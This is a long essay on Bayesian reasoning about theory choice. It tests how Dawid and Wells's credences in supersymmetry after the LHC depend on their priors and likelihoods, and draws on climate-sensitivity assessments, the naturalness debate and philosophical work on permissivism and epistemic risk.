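
### Which exceptions are reasonable?

People can have good reasons to be more optimistic about one question than another. A physicist may know several half-developed ideas that could explain one coincidence but none that could explain another. It would be odd to require that physicist to give both coincidences the same probability of having an unknown explanation.

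Agent B*, who agrees with B except about naturalness, is an exception of this kind. According to Dawid and Wells, B* differs because B* doubts that fine-tuning is a good guide to new physics and thinks the separation of scales may have an anthropic explanation. For example, physical constants might vary between regions of the universe, with observers able to exist only where the two scales lie far apart. This exception slightly lowers the credence before the collider and makes no difference afterwards.

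An exception for the Higgs mass could lower A's final credence more. If A thought it 50 per cent probable that something other than supersymmetry or unification guarantees a light Higgs boson, A's final credence would be 0.54. To bring it down to 0.5, that probability would have to be 84 per cent, whereas A gives only about 1 per cent to an unconceived explanation of each of the other findings.

There are some grounds for raising this probability. Dawid and Wells mention theories in which the Higgs boson is made of smaller parts, although these now fit the data poorly. They also mention asymptotic safety, the proposal that the known forces, including gravity, remain well behaved at arbitrarily high energies. It may limit the Higgs mass more strictly than supersymmetry does. Even the Standard Model requires a fairly light Higgs boson to remain valid up to the Planck scale.

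The last point is a problem for the model, because many people who doubt supersymmetry expect no new physics until very high energies, and they also have reason to expect a light Higgs boson. Suppose the likelihood under the Standard Model alone is therefore 0.6, as it is under unification alone, instead of 0.3. A's final credence becomes 0.57, and C's becomes 0.13 instead of 0.19. C's credence is then two fifths lower than before the collider, which is no longer a negligible fall.

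A plausible test for what counts as a reason is that it must concern the question itself, and that the person would have accepted it before knowing which way the evidence pointed. B*'s doubts about fine-tuning pass easily, because they do not depend on what the collider found. An interest in asymptotic safety passes if the physicist took the idea seriously before the Higgs discovery, but not if the interest began when the Higgs mass turned out to favour supersymmetry. However, people rarely write down their priors in advance, so it may be impossible to tell whether an exception is honest or just convenient.

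Dawid and Wells also make an exception, by giving every agent the same probability of 0.1 for another explanation of the light Higgs boson. They assume that a pessimist's doubts about known alternatives and openness to unknown ones cancel out, which isn't guaranteed. The assumption makes little difference, though. If C used 0.2 and A used 0.05, following the pattern for the other findings, C would end at 0.18 and A would still end at 0.61.

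### Dividing up the evidence

The rule against unexplained differences resembles the principle of indifference and shares one of its weaknesses. Both require a list of things to treat equally, and there may be more than one reasonable list.

The model gives the unified families and the converging couplings separate unconceived explanations. But both findings concern how the forces fit together, so a physicist might expect one explanation to cover both. Suppose A gives the usual 0.0125 to a single explanation that covers both and nothing to separate ones. Under the Standard Model alone, the two findings together then have a weight of

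0.032 × 0.001 + 0.0125 = 0.0125

compared with 0.0006 in the original calculation. The evidence for unification becomes much weaker, and A's credence in supersymmetry is 0.48 before the collider and 0.30 afterwards, instead of 0.82 and 0.61.

A is as optimistic as before and treats every unconceived explanation alike, but the final credence is half as high. The right division is a question about physics, and physicists can discuss it by asking what sort of principle might explain both findings. This is the best reply, but consistency of attitude does not answer the question. Consistency restricts the change in credence better than it restricts the level of credence. With the shared explanation, A's odds fall to 0.47 times their former value, well within the limits of 0.29 and 0.96.

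### Consistent bias and selected evidence

A person can also be consistently wrong. Suppose someone shares C's other priors but gives a probability of 0.3 to each unconceived explanation of the unified families, the converging couplings and the separation of scales. This person's credence in supersymmetry rises from 0.06 before the collider to 0.07 afterwards, because the Higgs mass outweighs the failed search and naturalness never counted for much. The person satisfies the requirement, and so would someone equally extreme in the other direction.

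But a consistent bias is easier to expose than an inconsistent one. If 0.3 were the right probability, about three in ten striking coincidences in particle physics should have turned out to have explanations that nobody had thought of at the time. Historians could try to check that. Someone who makes a separate excuse for each unwelcome finding makes no such prediction. The field's record can therefore provide evidence against an extreme general attitude, although people may disagree about how strong that evidence is.

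The choice of evidence is a more serious problem, because the requirement of consistency applies only to the evidence on the list. Dawid and Wells do not calculate the strength of the informal arguments that raise A's prior for supersymmetry from 0.025 to 0.10, and the requirement does not constrain it. Without that increase, A's final credence would be 0.26 instead of 0.61.

For example, a possible dark matter particle raises the prior, but the model omits the underground experiments that have looked for such particles without a confirmed detection. If those failed searches had a likelihood of 0.5 under supersymmetry and 1 otherwise, A's credence would fall from 0.61 to 0.43. The 0.5 is only illustrative, and many supersymmetric particles would escape these searches. Still, anyone who counts dark matter in favour of supersymmetry should be willing to count the failed searches as evidence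 too.

Even describing a finding involves a choice. The model uses only the fact that the Higgs mass is below 150 GeV, although the mass is known to be 125 GeV. The exact value contains more information and need not favour supersymmetry by the same factor, since different versions of the theory predict different masses below the limit.

A defender of the argument can reply that these criticisms apply the argument's own principle. Anyone who notices a missing item can demand that it be added to the list, and the calculation shows what difference it makes. This is an advantage over an unexplained overall impression. But nobody can know when the list is complete, and people who share an enthusiasm may all overlook the same item.

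### Climate sensitivity and a joint prior

Climate scientists face a related problem, but they can build much of the consistency into the mathematics. Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979, a report led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013 and assigned it a probability of at least 66 per cent.

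Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, combined three kinds of evidence: knowledge of individual processes, such as how clouds respond to warming; the warming observed since the nineteenth century; and evidence from past climates, especially the last ice age. Earlier studies had often used slightly different definitions of sensitivity, so Sherwood and colleagues related all three kinds of evidence to one quantity, S, based on how the climate would respond over the 150 years after a sudden increase in carbon dioxide.

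S depends on the feedback λ, which describes how the planet's heat balance changes with each degree of warming. It is negative if a warmer planet loses more heat to space. If F is the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, about 4 watts per square metre, then

S = −F / λ

and, if errors in the three kinds of evidence are independent,

P(λ | all evidence) ∝ P(processes | λ) × P(recent warming | λ) × P(past climates | λ) × P(λ)

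The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The same λ appears in every factor, so nobody can assume a low sensitivity when interpreting the ice age and a high one when interpreting the twentieth century. In the supersymmetry model, however, the probabilities of unconceived explanations concern separate propositions, so Dawid and Wells have to add a rule requiring consistency.

A joint prior still has to be chosen. *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* (Marvel and Webb, 2025) explains that the 2020 assessment, to which Marvel and Webb both contributed, used a flat prior on λ as its baseline. Because S is inversely proportional to λ, this gives S a prior density proportional to 1/S², which makes values near 2°C four times as probable as values near 4°C. One of the assessment's alternative calculations used a flat prior on S instead. *How Much Does New Research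 Inform Us About Existential Climate Risk?*, an online discussion of the results, considers that choice wrong.

The baseline calculation gave a 66 per cent range of 2.6 to 3.9°C, less than half as wide as the IPCC's 2013 range. With other priors and more cautious assumptions about the evidence, the range stayed between 2.3 and 4.5°C. The assumptions mattered more for extreme values. The 5 to 95 per cent range was 2.3 to 4.7°C in the baseline, and its bounds reached 2.0 and 5.7°C across the tests.

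Sherwood and colleagues attribute the narrowing partly to the agreement between the three kinds of evidence and partly to their judgement that the evidence is largely independent. They warn that all three depend partly on climate models, so a model error could affect them all in the same direction, and consistency would then make the conclusion look more secure than it is.

### When the shared quantity is not quite the same

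The climate's feedback may also differ between periods. The ice age was colder than today, and recent warming has had a different geographical pattern from the warming expected in the long run. Marvel and Webb show how to represent such differences with extra parameters, each with its own prior. For recent warming, the 2020 assessment allowed for a geographical pattern effect of 0.5 watts per square metre per degree, give or take 0.3. This moves the most likely λ from −1.53 to −1.0 and, with F at 4, the corresponding S from 2.6 to 4.0°C.

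That exception is large, but it is stated openly, so a critic can ask what supports it and recalculate the result with a different value. Some later work suggests that the assessment overestimated the pattern effect.

Treating different kinds of evidence as measurements of the same quantity can also produce false precision. Suppose two kinds of evidence give bell-shaped likelihoods of equal width. Multiplying them gives a curve about 30 per cent narrower than either, even if their peaks lie far apart. Marvel and Webb call this conflict between peaks the Twin Peaks problem, and suggest that the two kinds of evidence may then be measuring different things.

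Marvel and Webb propose using a random-effects model when studies conflict. Each study j has its own true value yⱼ, which differs from a common value Y by an amount typically about the size of τ. If τ is 0, all the studies measure the same thing. If τ is large, one study provides little information about another. Marvel and Webb apply this model to estimates of how much colder the last ice age was than the modern climate. With τ fixed at 0, they find a 90 per cent range of 4.5 to 4.8°C. When they estimate τ from the data, the range becomes 4.8 to 5.9°C, which is much wider and hardly overlaps with the first.

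The same method would also work for the probabilities of unconceived explanations. A physicist could give these probabilities a common centre and a modest spread, rather than the spread of zero that strict consistency of attitude requires. B*'s doubts about naturalness would then be ordinary variation, while a probability of 0.84 for another explanation of the Higgs mass would need a special defence. The spread would need a prior too, but people could at least state how much inconsistency they were allowing.

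### What has changed since the assessment

Once scientists have a joint calculation, they can replace one part and keep the rest. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* (Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reused the method and code of the 2020 assessment, mainly changing the correction for the geographical pattern of ice-age cooling. In *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*, Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) used satellite data to revise the cloud feedback. They found that climate models contain too little cloud ice and therefore underestimate how much more sunlight clouds will reflect as ice turns to liquid.

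The revision lowers the cloud feedback from 0.54 to 0.30 watts per square metre per degree. Applied directly to a sensitivity of 3.2°C, this change would reduce it to about 2.7°C. But in the joint calculation, the median falls only from 3.2 to 3.0°C and the 66 per cent range moves from 2.6–4.0°C to 2.5–3.7°C, because the calculation also uses evidence from recent warming and past climates. Dawid and Wells want physicists to show similar restraint when they learn of a failed search. The result of Zhou and colleagues is provisional, since it relies on a relationship found in only eight climate models.

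Other recent evidence points towards higher values. *Climate Sensitivity*, an online essay, describes a 2025 study in which Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with low sensitivity do not reproduce the growth in the earth's energy imbalance between 2001 and 2023. It also cites a 2023 estimate of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, which the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues derived largely from the end of the ice age.

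Nicholas Lewis, the main critic of the 2020 assessment, reanalysed the evidence in 2022 and found a much lower sensitivity. His median was 2.2°C and his likely range 1.8 to 2.7°C, according to a US Energy Department report quoted in *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025), a blog post critical of the report. He objected to the assessment's subjective priors, its statistical methods and some of its input data, so his lower result does not measure the effect of the prior alone. The dispute continued in 2025 with Lewis's *Comment on “Opinion: Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?”*, a reply to an article by Steven Sherwood and Chris Forest. Both sides combine the evidence through a single sensitivity, but their likely ranges overlap only between 2.6 and 2.7°C.

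## What the requirement leaves open

Agents A and C are each consistent in their attitude towards the findings, yet A ends with a credence of 0.61 in supersymmetry and C with 0.19. Consistency does not determine how optimistic a person should be, and some inputs to the calculation have little to do with optimism about theory building. Changing the inputs to Dawid and Wells's model a few at a time shows how much the final credence depends on each.

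### Exchanging priors between the optimist and the pessimist

A's priors for supersymmetry and unification are twice C's, while C's probabilities for unconceived explanations and for the logarithmic measure are four times A's. Someone could combine either pair of theory priors with either attitude and still treat all the evidence alike.

| Theory priors | Attitude to unconceived explanations | Credence in supersymmetry before the collider | After |
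|---|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| C's | A's | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| A's | C's | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| C's | C's | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Before the collider, the attitude matters more than the theory priors. Replacing A's attitude with C's divides the odds on supersymmetry by 4.8, while replacing A's theory priors with C's divides them by 2.7. After the collider, the theory priors matter slightly more, with a factor of 2.5 against 2.0 for the attitude. This changes because the support from naturalness, which A valued more than C did, has gone, and because a light Higgs boson favours supersymmetry most strongly over the Standard Model alone, which is the main rival for anyone who thinks unconceived explanations fairly probable.

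The theory priors have such a large effect because nearly all of A's credence in supersymmetry is in the theory that combines it with unification. That theory's prior is the product of the other two, so halving both reduces it from 0.005 to 0.00125.

### Testing the floor on priors

Dawid and Wells consider priors much below C's hard to defend. If C's theory priors were a tenth as high, at 0.005 for supersymmetry and 0.0025 for unification, C's credence in supersymmetry would be 0.007 both before and after the collider. The evidence that raises A's credence from 0.10 to 0.82 would raise C's only from 0.005 to 0.007. With theory priors a tenth as high, even A would reach only 0.11 before the collider and end at 0.05.

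The recommended range for an unsupported theory, 1 to 3 per cent, also allows widely different conclusions. With A's attitude, giving both theories a prior of 1 per cent leads to a final credence of 0.07, and giving both 3 per cent leads to 0.27. With C's attitude, the figures are 0.03 and 0.14. The higher published credences therefore depend a good deal on the informal arguments that raise the priors above this range.

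A track record could in principle support the floor. *The Intrinsic and Extrinsic Hierarchy Problems* (Wells, 2025) mentions seven approaches to the problem of the gap between the Higgs and Planck scales, including supersymmetry, composite Higgs bosons and extra dimensions of space. The LHC has found no evidence for any of them. Even if all seven have failed, the formula (successes + 1) / (cases + 2) still gives the next theory a chance of 1 in 9. It would take about 100 failures without a success to lower the estimate to 1 per cent, and about 1,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent, which is roughly a tenth of C's starting prior.

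This helps Dawid and Wells somewhat, but the formula favors new theories because it starts from even odds. The number of failures also depends on what counts as a separate theory. A physicist could reach several hundred quite quickly by counting each published variant, but will never get near that number by counting only broad ideas.

The damage from low theory priors also depends on the model's assumption that supersymmetry and unification are independent. If the person with a tenth of C's priors were sure that unification never occurs without supersymmetry, the prior of the combined theory would be 0.0025 instead of 0.0000125. The credence in supersymmetry would then be 0.35 before the collider and 0.34 after it, higher than C's. This case is extreme, but how closely two speculative theories are linked is a question about physics, and optimists can disagree about it.

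### Likelihoods that do not depend on attitude

Some of the likelihoods are also judgements that a consistent person could make differently. The next table shows the results of changing three of them, one at a time, with everything else left as published.

| Change | A before | A after | C before | C after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Accidental convergence of the couplings: 4.7 per cent instead of 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
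| No proton decay under unification alone: 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Split versions: 10 per cent of supersymmetry's prior instead of 50 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Dawid and Wells consider 4.7 per cent an upper limit, so the first change is probably too harsh.

The second change is better justified, because the published likelihoods seem to count one difficulty twice. The model gives unification alone a likelihood of 0.2 for the poor convergence of the couplings, and another of 0.1 for the rapid proton decay that follows from the low energy at which they come closest. But Dawid and Wells themselves argue that the two problems are not independent, because the large corrections that could make the couplings meet would also allow them to meet at about 10¹⁶ GeV, where protons last long enough. Someone who has already accepted a likelihood of 0.2 because such corrections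 are unattractive should not also apply the full penalty for proton decay. Raising the proton decay likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5, the value for unification with supersymmetry, more than halves A's final credence.

The third change drops the equal division of supersymmetry's prior between ordinary and split versions. If split versions get only a tenth of the prior, the likelihood of finding no superpartners under supersymmetry drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Supersymmetry also explains the separation of scales slightly better, since more of its versions are natural, and this raises credences in it before the collider results. A's odds then fall by a factor of 22 and C's by a factor of 7. The earlier result that nobody's odds should fall below 0.29 of their former value therefore holds only for people who accept the equal division.

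Physicists could have checked at the time whether dividing the prior equally between ordinary and split versions matched their expectations of a discovery at the LHC. The separation of scales favours ordinary versions, so by the time the collider started, A should have put only about a fifth of the probability of supersymmetry on split versions. A should then have given a discovery a probability of about 0.65, and C about 0.14. If A had put only a tenth of the prior on split versions, A's figure would have been about 0.85. A physicist who remembers being almost certain of a discovery probably did not divide the prior equally.

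### A two-hundredfold fall in the odds

In an earlier Bayesian study, *Should we still believe in constrained supersymmetry?*, Balázs, Buckley and colleagues (2012) reached a much harsher conclusion. They compared the constrained minimal supersymmetric standard model (CMSSM) with the Standard Model plus an unspecified dark matter particle. The CMSSM describes all the superpartners with four numbers and a sign. Two of the numbers are common masses, one for the spin-0 partners and one for the spin-½ partners, and Balázs and colleagues considered only values below 2 TeV for both.

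They used two priors for the parameters. One was logarithmic, and the other, which they called natural, favoured values that need little fine-tuning. The table gives the factor by which each set of data reduced the odds on the CMSSM.

| Data | Logarithmic prior | Natural prior |
|---|---|---|
| Higgs searches at LEP, and a search for dark matter | 14.7 | 18.6 |
| LHC searches for superpartners, 2011 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
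| Signs of a Higgs boson at the LHC, early 2012 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| All of these | 185 | 197 |
| All of these, ignoring the muon's magnetism | 8 | 26 |

A's odds fall only by a factor of 3. Much of the difference comes from the narrower hypothesis. With both common masses capped at 2 TeV, the CMSSM excludes the split versions, which hold all of A's remaining credence. A physicist could consistently accept both results.

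Surprisingly, the direct searches only halved the CMSSM's odds, which by coincidence is the same factor that Dawid and Wells use. Most of the reduction came from the Higgs boson. Older data, particularly a measurement of the muon's magnetism, favoured light superpartners, which in the CMSSM go with a Higgs mass of around 115 GeV. Only a small part of the remaining parameter range could produce a mass near 125 GeV, so averaging the likelihood over the whole range gave a heavy Occam penalty. Under the logarithmic prior, the early LHC signs of the boson cut the CMSSM's likelihood by a factor of 113 in this way, compared with 33 for the Standard Model. A slightly worse best fit added a factor of 1.8.

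If the muon measurement, whose value was disputed, is left out, heavier superpartners are plausible from the start. The total penalty then drops to between 8 and 26, and the penalties under the two parameter priors differ by a factor of 3 instead of being almost equal. Balázs and colleagues warn that even these penalties are probably too large, because their calculation sampled the heavier masses poorly.

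The use of relative odds explains less than one might expect. Balázs and colleagues leave the starting odds to the reader, so those odds have to include the appeal of supersymmetry as an explanation of dark matter or of the Higgs scale. In their example, someone who begins with odds of 50 to 1 on the CMSSM ends at 1 to 4, a fall by a factor of 200. But if A compared supersymmetry with the Standard Model alone, A's odds would fall by a factor of 2, even further from 200.

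The two analyses conflict more sharply over the Higgs mass, which counts in favour of supersymmetry in one and against it in the other. Dawid and Wells give a mass below 150 GeV a likelihood of 0.3 under the Standard Model, assuming that any mass up to 700 GeV was possible. Balázs and colleagues start from precision measurements of other particles, which had already indicated a Standard Model Higgs mass of about 90 GeV, give or take some 30 GeV. On that basis, the probability of a mass below 150 GeV is about 0.93, so the discovery of a light Higgs boson was hardly surprising.

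The order of the evidence doesn't affect final credences, so A still ends at 0.61 and C at 0.19. But if physicists already had good evidence for a light Higgs boson when the collider started, most of the support that a light Higgs gives supersymmetry should be counted in the credences before the collider. Counting all of it there raises A's earlier credence from 0.82 to 0.88 and C's from 0.22 to 0.39. The credence of C, the pessimist, then falls by half, whereas Dawid and Wells found almost no change. This seriously qualifies their main result, and it can happen even when everyone's attitudes are consistent.

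### Does fine-tuning support a probability claim?

Several of these likelihoods depend on treating a range of possible parameter values as a range of probabilities. In *Screams for Explanation* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder rejects this step in arguments from naturalness. A theory needs one measured value for each parameter. A probability distribution over the unobserved values plays no part in any prediction, so by Occam's razor, the theory should not include it. In passages that Fowlie quotes, Hossenfelder also objects that Bayesian comparisons do not penalize a theory for the extra assumption, such as a new symmetry, that makes it natural. A theory that allows fewer possibilities does not necessarily describe nature better.

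Wells, writing without Dawid, reaches a related doubt by a different route. He presents the problem of the Higgs mass as a paradox with three premises: physics just below the Planck scale follows a conventional theory, something selects that theory's parameters at random, and nature contains many heavy particles not yet discovered. The square of the Higgs mass would then be a difference between very large numbers,

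m_H² = M_X² − M_Y²

and the chance that two unrelated large numbers nearly cancel is tiny. The Higgs boson should therefore be extremely heavy, and it isn't.

Wells argues that the problem depends on the second premise, that the parameters could have been otherwise. If they could not, nobody can call their values improbable. He accepts the premise for the sake of the paradox and finds it intuitive, but admits that he cannot prove it. Given the premise, he thinks fine-tuning arguments can work even when the distribution is unknown. As long as the probability does not vary wildly, a more delicate cancellation occupies a smaller part of the range and is less probable.

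Fowlie replies to both that the probabilities describe what people know. Suppose a computer program prints either 0 or 1. It may be computing the 10,000th binary digit of pi, which could not be different, or it may be using a physical source of randomness. Someone who doesn't know how the program works is uncertain in both cases and can express that uncertainty as a probability. Likewise, the distribution over a parameter describes what people know and is not part of the physical theory, so it adds no structure that Occam's razor would remove.

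To show that fine-tuning matters on this reading, Fowlie compares two simplified models of the mass of the Z boson, one of the carriers of the weak force. Each has one unknown parameter, μ:

Model 0: M_Z² = μ²

Model 1: M_Z² = Λ² − μ²

Here Λ is the Planck scale, 10¹⁸ GeV, and the Z mass is about 100 GeV. In model 1, μ must agree with Λ to about one part in 10³² for the Z boson to be so light. If both models have the same logarithmic prior for μ, the Bayes factor for model 1 is

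M_Z² / (Λ² − M_Z²) ≈ 10⁻³²

Model 0 spreads its predictions for the Z mass evenly over all powers of ten, while model 1 puts nearly all of its probability close to the Planck scale. The model with the broader predictions is therefore favoured, unlike in Fowlie's example of the falling ball. A different prior can prevent this, but each option has a drawback. The prior in model 1 could be concentrated almost exactly on the required value, or the prior in model 0 could cover 10³² times as many powers of ten. A prior that strongly favours large values in both models also removes the difference, but then both predict a Z mass near the Planck scale.

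Fowlie concedes Hossenfelder's point that extra assumptions can make a theory less plausible. If someone believed in advance that theories without the large correction were 10³² times less plausible than those with it, their prior odds would cancel the Bayes factor. That is a very strong opinion, but it doesn't violate the rules of probability.

Fowlie seems right that a Bayesian can be uncertain about a fixed number without supposing that the universe chose it at random. But if the probabilities express a person's beliefs, the Bayes factor applies only to people who share the prior for μ and think the two models are the only options. For someone who gives a probability of 1 per cent to explanations nobody has thought of yet, a factor of 10³² shrinks to at most 100. A known random process for choosing parameters would make the strength of the argument independent of anyone's opinion, and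 this is roughly what Wells is asking for.

The dispute about naturalness no longer affects A's final credence, because the collider removed that evidence. But the same doubt applies to the converging couplings, where it matters a great deal. Someone who refused to assign a probability to their convergence, and so left it out, would end at 0.12 with A's other inputs and at 0.05 with C's.

### Setting priors after the data are known

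Dawid and Wells published their priors more than a decade after the first LHC results. Their "before" credences are meant to describe opinion before LEP2, the later phase of the LEP collider, which ended in 2000. Yet they give half the prior for supersymmetry to split versions, which physicists proposed only between 2003 and 2005, so in the mid-1990s those versions were themselves an unconceived alternative. A physicist of that time who gave a tenth of that prior to versions so heavy and fine-tuned would, with A's other inputs, now have a credence of 0.23.

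A defender can reply that the hypothesis always allowed heavy superpartners, whether or not anyone had worked out a model, and that a careful physicist should have assigned them more probability. That may be true, but it is much easier to see after experiments have failed to find the lighter ones.

Wells describes the same change of view in terms of two questions. He suggests that many physicists had unconsciously asked at what superpartner mass fine-tuning begins to make them uncomfortable, which is about 1 TeV. To judge how much the LHC has ruled out, they should ask above what mass they are sure the fine-tuning would be too great to occur in nature. His tentative answer is around 1,000 TeV. He concludes that the expectation of a discovery at the LHC was more a hope than a rigorous prediction.

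The choice of question strongly affects the calculation. Suppose that the superpartners share a single mass, that its prior is flat in the logarithm from 0.1 TeV up to some maximum, and that the collider would have found anything below 2.4 TeV, about the current experimental limit for the gluon's partner. The likelihood of finding nothing is 0.07 if the maximum is 3 TeV, 0.31 if it is 10 TeV and 0.65 if it is 1,000 TeV. With A's other inputs, the final credence is 0.17, 0.49 or 0.67 respectively. Wells's second question may well be better, but he published it after the answer to the first had led to disappointment.

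Hindsight can also affect the choice of parameter values. Balázs and colleagues acknowledge that their priors were never free of data, because the standard CMSSM setup already uses the measured Z boson mass. They add that a good theoretical reason to consider only parameter values that give the right Higgs mass would remove most of their penalty. If someone found such a reason now, it would be hard to tell whether it would have seemed convincing before 2012. The same doubt applies to how the evidence is described, because Dawid and Wells deliberately worded their findings to resemble what the theories predict.

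People can write down their priors and likelihoods before seeing new data, which offers some protection. Wells points out that the LHC's limits on superpartner masses reach only about ten times the Higgs boson's mass, and thinks it may be too early to give up on the theory. But further searches at the LHC will test A's remaining credence only weakly. If the probability of another complete failure were 0.9 under split supersymmetry, that result would lower A's credence from 0.61 to 0.58.

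## Attitudes to epistemic risk as a basis for priors

Writing priors down in advance stops people from adjusting them to suit the results, but people still have to decide which priors to use. Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence can settle that choice. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition, so agents A and C cannot both be rational. Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes permits several.

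Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism with an example from the philosopher Gideon Rosen. Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on the losing side is irrational. The experts share most of the evidence, which is in books and papers. A defender of uniqueness might reply that no two people ever have quite the same evidence, because they have led different lives. Schoenfield points out that if the layout of grocery stores in Ohio also counted as relevant evidence, nobody could say that a palaeontologist has more of it than a philosopher who knows more about grocery stores.

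Uniqueness also implies surprising precision. A person would have to see some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, before it became rational to believe that all ravens are black.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Roger White, a defender of uniqueness, objected in 2005 that permissivism makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose the evidence permits a person either to believe a theory or to disbelieve it, and that one pill produces belief and another produces disbelief. If both are equally rational, taking one of the pills at random seems as good a way of reaching the truth as studying the evidence, which can't be right.

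Schoenfield replies that people weigh evidence by their own standards, which they consider more likely to lead to the truth than others. For a Bayesian, these standards are the person's priors and conditional probabilities. A person therefore has a reason to refuse the pill. If it changed the belief but not the standards, they might end up with a belief that is unjustified by their own standards. If it changed the standards too, they would end up with standards they now consider less reliable. Nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on them, but this is also true of people who believe in uniqueness.

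Schoenfield applies the same reasoning to people who discover that they would have believed something else if they had grown up in a different community. Someone who solves a logic problem and then learns that they may have taken a reason-distorting drug should lose confidence, because their reasoning may have been irrational. But if the other community's standards are different but no more rational, the discovery doesn't require people to lose much confidence.

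Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also rejects White's arguments. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, thinks Schoenfield's answer fails as it stands, although a different appeal to standards might work.

One weakness of the answer is that any prior would pass the test. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, gives a credence x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the proposition is true and x² if it is false. Someone whose own credence is r expects the credence x to receive a penalty of

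(x − r)² + r(1 − r)

which is smallest when x equals r. A physicist with a prior of 0.01 and another with a prior of 0.1 therefore both expect their own prior to be the most accurate. Measures with this property are called strictly proper. Schoenfield's reply explains why people need not regard their own priors as arbitrary, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust them.

### From beliefs to priors

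In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) offers a positive reason for permissivism. He treats choosing credences as a decision in which only their accuracy counts. Any choice carries epistemic risk, the risk of ending up with inaccurate credences. In 1897 the philosopher William James distinguished two goals, believing truths and avoiding errors, and thought people could reasonably care more about either one.

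For plain belief, this difference is easy to calculate. In an example from Schwarz's *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, the evidence supports a proposition to degree 0.8. If a true belief is worth +1 and a false one −1, believing the proposition has an expected value of 0.6, so it is better than suspending judgement. If a false belief is worth −10, the expected value is −1.2, so suspending judgement is better.

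The same method doesn't work for credences. If the evidence supports a proposition to degree 0.8, a credence of 0.8 has the highest expected accuracy on every strictly proper measure, so people who value accuracy differently should still have the same credence. Pettigrew therefore puts the attitude to risk into the rule for choosing a prior. Someone who has no credences yet cannot calculate expected accuracy, so the rule has to work without probabilities.

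The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the best worst case. This rule is so cautious that someone following it would choose an option that pays 1 or 1.01 over one that pays 0.99 or 1,000. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested using a weighted average of the best and worst cases, and treated the weight as a measure of a person's optimism. Pettigrew prefers to call what it measures an attitude to risk, because "optimism" sounds like an opinion about how the world is.

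Hurwicz's rule ignores every case between the best and the worst, so Pettigrew extends it. Under his Generalised Hurwicz Criterion, a person chooses weights λ₁ to λₙ that are not negative and add up to 1, and scores each option as

λ₁ × (value in the best case) + λ₂ × (value in the second-best case) + … + λₙ × (value in the worst case)

The person then picks an option with the highest score. Each weight belongs to a place in the ranking, not to a particular possibility, so the weights do not measure how probable anything is.

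### Three possibilities

Suppose that exactly one of three theories is true and that nobody has any evidence yet. A prior assigns the theories credences c₁, c₂ and c₃. If the first theory is true, the Brier penalty is (1 − c₁)² + c₂² + c₃², and a lower penalty means greater accuracy. The table compares three priors for a cautious person with weights (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and a bold person with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

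| Prior | Penalty if theory 1 is true | If theory 2 is true | If theory 3 is true | Weighted, cautious | Weighted, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.18 | 0.76 |

The cautious person does best with the uniform prior, which gives each theory a third. The bold person does best by using the weights as credences. But the criterion doesn't determine which theory should get 0.5, because the best, middle and worst penalties are the same whatever the order. The bold person may therefore adopt any of six priors.

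These results hold for every strictly proper measure that treats the three theories alike. Label the theories so that c₁ is the highest credence and c₃ the lowest. The prior is then most accurate if theory 1 is true and least accurate if theory 3 is true, so its score is

λ₁ × (accuracy if 1 is true) + λ₂ × (accuracy if 2 is true) + λ₃ × (accuracy if 3 is true)

This is also the accuracy that someone with credences λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ would expect the prior to have. Under a strictly proper measure, that expected accuracy is highest when the prior equals those credences, so the bold person's prior is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

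The cautious person can't copy the weights in this way. A prior that gave theory 3 a credence of 0.5 would be most accurate if theory 3 were true, so that case would get the weight of 0.2, not 0.5. Cautious weights are larger for the cases where a prior is less accurate, so a prior's score is never above the plain average of its three accuracies. That average is the accuracy someone with equal credences would expect, and it is highest for the uniform prior. The uniform prior is equally accurate in all three cases, so its score equals its average and is higher than any other prior's.

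Pettigrew proves a version for any number of possibilities. Wherever the weights rise from one place to the next, the person has to average them until the sequence no longer rises. The weights (1/6, 2/3, 1/6), which favour the middle case, become (5/12, 5/12, 1/6), so the person must pick one theory to treat as less probable than the other two. A risk-neutral person, whose three weights are equal, must adopt the uniform prior, as a cautious person must.

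### What the criterion rules out

The criterion permits a cautious person only one prior and the bold person above six, but those six can lead to quite different conclusions. Suppose new evidence is ten times as probable under theory 1 as under either of the others. The bold person's credence in theory 1 becomes 0.91, 0.81 or 0.71, depending on whether it began at 0.5, 0.3 or 0.2. Pettigrew uses the criterion only to choose the first prior and then requires ordinary Bayesian updating, so the difference persists.

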